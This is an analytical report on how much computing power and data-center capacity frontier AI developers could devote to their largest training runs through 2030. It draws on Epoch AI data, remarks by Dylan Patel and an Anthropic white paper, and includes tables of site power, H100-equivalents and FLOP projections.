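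The figures for training and experiments look inconsistent because companies use the word "training" loosely. OpenAI's $3 billion seems to have gone mostly to experiments. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs that produced OpenAI's released models and found that most of the company's 2024 computing had gone to experiments. The same was true of smaller companies. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo video models, used about 12% of its research and development computing for final training runs in 2025, close to OpenAI's proportion. If final runs take 12% of research and development computing, and research and development takes 60% of a company's total computing, its final runs together use about 7% of the total.

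One run can briefly use a larger share than that. Patel said that *pre-training* Anthropic's Mythos model, the stage in which it learned from a huge body of text, used less than 200 MW for about two months. Anthropic had roughly 2 GW at the time, so the run took up to 10% of its power but less than 2% of a full year's computing. The 10% column in the tables above is therefore close to current practice, while 25% and 40% would be major changes.

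Patel gave several reasons why Anthropic didn't use more. Coordinating many clusters and training across several sites are both hard. After pre-training, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Extra attempts don't always improve the model.

Large runs are also expensive. A 4 GW run lasting 200 days uses 2.2 gigawatt-years, which would cost $22 to 33 billion to rent at Patel's prices. If the same computers could have earned $50 billion per gigawatt-year from customers, the developer would give up about $110 billion in revenue. A 16 GW run of the same length would cost four times as much. A company would need great confidence in the new model to give up that revenue, unless it had more computing capacity than its customers would use.

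Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for model-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But developers are serving users more efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which leaves more room for training.

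Patel expects developers to put a growing share of their computing into research and training, because a better model is worth more to them than another year's sales. He also expects training to take more of that share as AI systems automate research and as models keep learning after release. He pointed out that Anthropic's monthly revenue gains had leveled off during 2026 even though it was adding more computing every month. That is weak evidence, since competition or the company's decision to hold back its best model could have had the same effect. The white paper cites a theoretical argument for a more stable split, which is that a company should spend similar amounts on training and inference because spending on each makes the other more valuable.

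### The largest single sites

A run is easiest to manage on one site. In September 2026 the record was about 946 MW of IT power, at xAI's Colossus 2, and by the end of November that site had reached 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's data on sites under construction suggest that the record won't keep doubling every ten months:

| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
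| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| March 2028 (projected) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

The projections imply that the capacity of the largest site will double about every 18 months. At that rate, it would reach nearly 5 GW in early 2030. If it instead kept doubling every ten months from June 2026, it would reach about 4.7 GW in May 2028, twice the projected figure, and about 18 GW in early 2030. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a bigger site could still appear before 2030.

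Some of the projected dates may also slip. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's campus in New Mexico to reach 1,750 MW in 2028, for example, but SemiAnalysis doesn't expect any power there until 2029.

Computing capacity should stay closer to its trend of 3.3-fold growth a year, because new sites will use more efficient chips. When the analysts varied the data to allow for errors in their estimates, 90% of the results for this trend fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

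The largest site doesn't necessarily host the largest run. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so one run is unlikely to use all of it. Amazon built New Carlisle so that it could support a single very large run, but it may use the site for smaller runs or for inference if nobody needs one that big.

Site size doesn't seem to have been the tightest limit on training runs so far. New Carlisle, which serves only Anthropic, had 626 MW at the end of 2025, over three times the power that Patel says Mythos used for pre-training. Anthropic may have had reasons not to train there, such as the choice of chips, but it could probably have done a larger training run.

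### Training across several campuses

A developer that needs more power than one site offers can spread a training run over several. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch of data. The sites then combine the corrections they calculated, update their copies and start the next batch.

This requires fast links. If a model has 10 trillion parameters and the correction to each parameter takes two bytes, each of two campuses has to send the other 20 terabytes for every batch. If a batch takes 20 seconds and the campuses send data while they compute, the link has to carry a terabyte a second, about as much as a single chip exchanges with its neighbors in a rack. Distance adds little delay if each batch takes several seconds, because light travels 2,000 km through fiber in about 10 milliseconds.

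The practical problems of training across several campuses are harder. The developer needs a lot of fiber between the sites. Every campus has to wait for the slowest one, so a fault at one can stop them all. Combining different kinds of chips in one training run is harder still, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Even if it has 18 GW at the end of 2027, the part that uses any one kind of chip will be smaller.

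Among publicly known efforts, Google's have gone furthest in training a single model across several data centers. It trained its Gemini models at data centers in separate metropolitan areas, though it hasn't said how far apart they were. The Gemini 1.5 models used groups of 4,096 chips at several data centers. Google has also reportedly built training clusters that span 15 to 50 miles. Other researchers have trained models on computers scattered around the world, but those models were far smaller than the leading ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI said that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale.

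The gap between these demonstrations and a run of several gigawatts is large, but developers can close it in stages. For example, if OpenAI linked its Abilene campus to the one it plans in neighboring Shackelford County, the two would have about 2.2 GW of IT power, nearly as much as Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI's October 2025 study found no technical barrier to a 10 GW run across about two dozen distant sites, but nobody has tried anything close to that.

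Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Many copies of a model can attempt tasks independently, wherever there is spare capacity, and send back only their results. The developer must periodically send each site an updated model. If this kind of training keeps growing, a run could use several gigawatts in total even if no site has more than one or two.

In a 2025 white paper, Anthropic predicted that the largest training runs would need networks of data centers with 5 GW of capacity by 2027. That would be at least 25 times the power Anthropic used to pre-train Mythos, and about 30% of the capacity it would have at the end of 2027 according to Patel's figures. Anthropic said in the paper that it had no concrete plan for such a network and that reaching 5 GW by 2027 would require much faster growth than the historical trend.

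### From gigawatts to training compute

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (their *utilization*), and the length of the run. Utilization is typically 30 to 40%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 35% utilization, the whole site could therefore complete:

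1.4 million × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about eight times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, so training with 8-bit numbers could raise the total to 8 × 10²⁷. According to the white paper, developers probably won't get the full doubling, because less precise numbers can make training worse or reduce utilization.

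Colossus 2's figures work out to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, new chips will provide about 3 million per gigawatt at the end of 2029. The table below converts several cases at 35% utilization. The two 2030 cases use the white paper's facility power divided by 1.25.

| Run | IT power | H100-equivalents | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
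| Mythos pre-training, at most | 0.2 GW | 220,000 | 60 | 4–8 × 10²⁶ |
| All of Colossus 2, 2026 | 1.25 GW | 1.4 million | 100 | 4–8 × 10²⁷ |
| All of Hyperion, early 2028 | 1.7 GW | 3.7 million | 100 | 1–2 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 GW projection, 2030 | 3.2 GW | 10 million | 200 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 16 GW projection, 2030 | 12.8 GW | 39 million | 200 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ |

The first figure in each range assumes 16-bit training and the second assumes 8-bit. The last two rows assume 8-bit. If efficiency improved by only 30% a year, the figures for 2030 would be a fifth lower.

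The results for 2030 agree well with the trend behind the projection. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030 and require about 11 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest feasible run, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would require about 7 GW.

A single site would be enough to stay on the trend for another year or so. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest in early 2028 would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Meta could just about do by using all of Hyperion for 100 days. The 2030 run would need several times as many chips as Hyperion will have in 2028, so a developer would have to build a much larger site or train across several.

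Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run in late 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. With the chips available then, that would take about 1.6 GW, which is in the middle of the 10% column for 2027. A developer could therefore reach that size without changing how it divides its computers among different uses.

### Has training compute kept growing?

The forecasts for 2030 assume that training compute keeps growing at about the rate it has since 2018, but there is little evidence from 2026 to test this. There appears to be no public estimate of the total training compute of any closed frontier model released that year. The closest substitute is Patel's remark about Mythos, which suggests a pre-training run of at most 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or less if Anthropic used older chips. Extending the trend from Grok 4 gives slightly more than 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026.

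That doesn't show the trend has broken. The figure leaves out reinforcement learning, which Patel said used less power at any one time but could have lasted much longer. His interviewer suspected that reinforcement learning took more compute in total. If so, Mythos could be on the trend. The estimate also comes from one remark in an interview, and another developer may have trained something larger.

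GPT-5 is another reason for caution, because it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found that more reinforcement learning on a smaller model was a better use of its computers than another increase in size. A company's newest model therefore does not always come from its largest training run, and a new method can interrupt growth for a year or more without necessarily ending it. According to the white paper, total compute kept growing through earlier changes in method, such as the shift from image recognition to language models, and reasoning models also improve with more training.

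Small differences in the growth rate have large effects by 2030. The table starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 and uses the same assumptions as the projections above, with 8-bit training for 200 days:

| Growth in training compute per year | Largest run, early 2030 | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 11 GW |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.4 GW |
| 2-fold | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.4 GW |

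Training compute for the largest run has to grow about 3.4-fold a year for that run to reach even 4 GW by 2030. If it only doubled each year, the 2030 run would fit in a data center half the size of those operating in 2026. Total capacity could still grow quickly then, because developers would use it to run experiments and serve customers instead. If training runs still lasted 100 days, each would need twice the power shown.

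Safety concerns have also started to affect training. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and it had not yet released its Astra model when Patel spoke in August. Anthropic was also holding back a model that Patel said many people believed was the next version of Mythos. At 4.2-fold annual growth, a two-week delay reduces a run's compute by about 5%. A one-year delay would cut the largest run of early 2030 to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2.6 GW.

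Data centers keep opening during a pause, so a developer can partly catch up by starting its next run on a larger cluster. The effect on revenue could last longer. Patel expects companies that can't release their best models to earn less from each gigawatt, which would leave them less able to outbid others for new capacity. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 15% rather than 20% of the 275 GW he expects at the end of 2029, a run using a tenth of either company's capacity would have about 4 GW instead of 5.5 GW.
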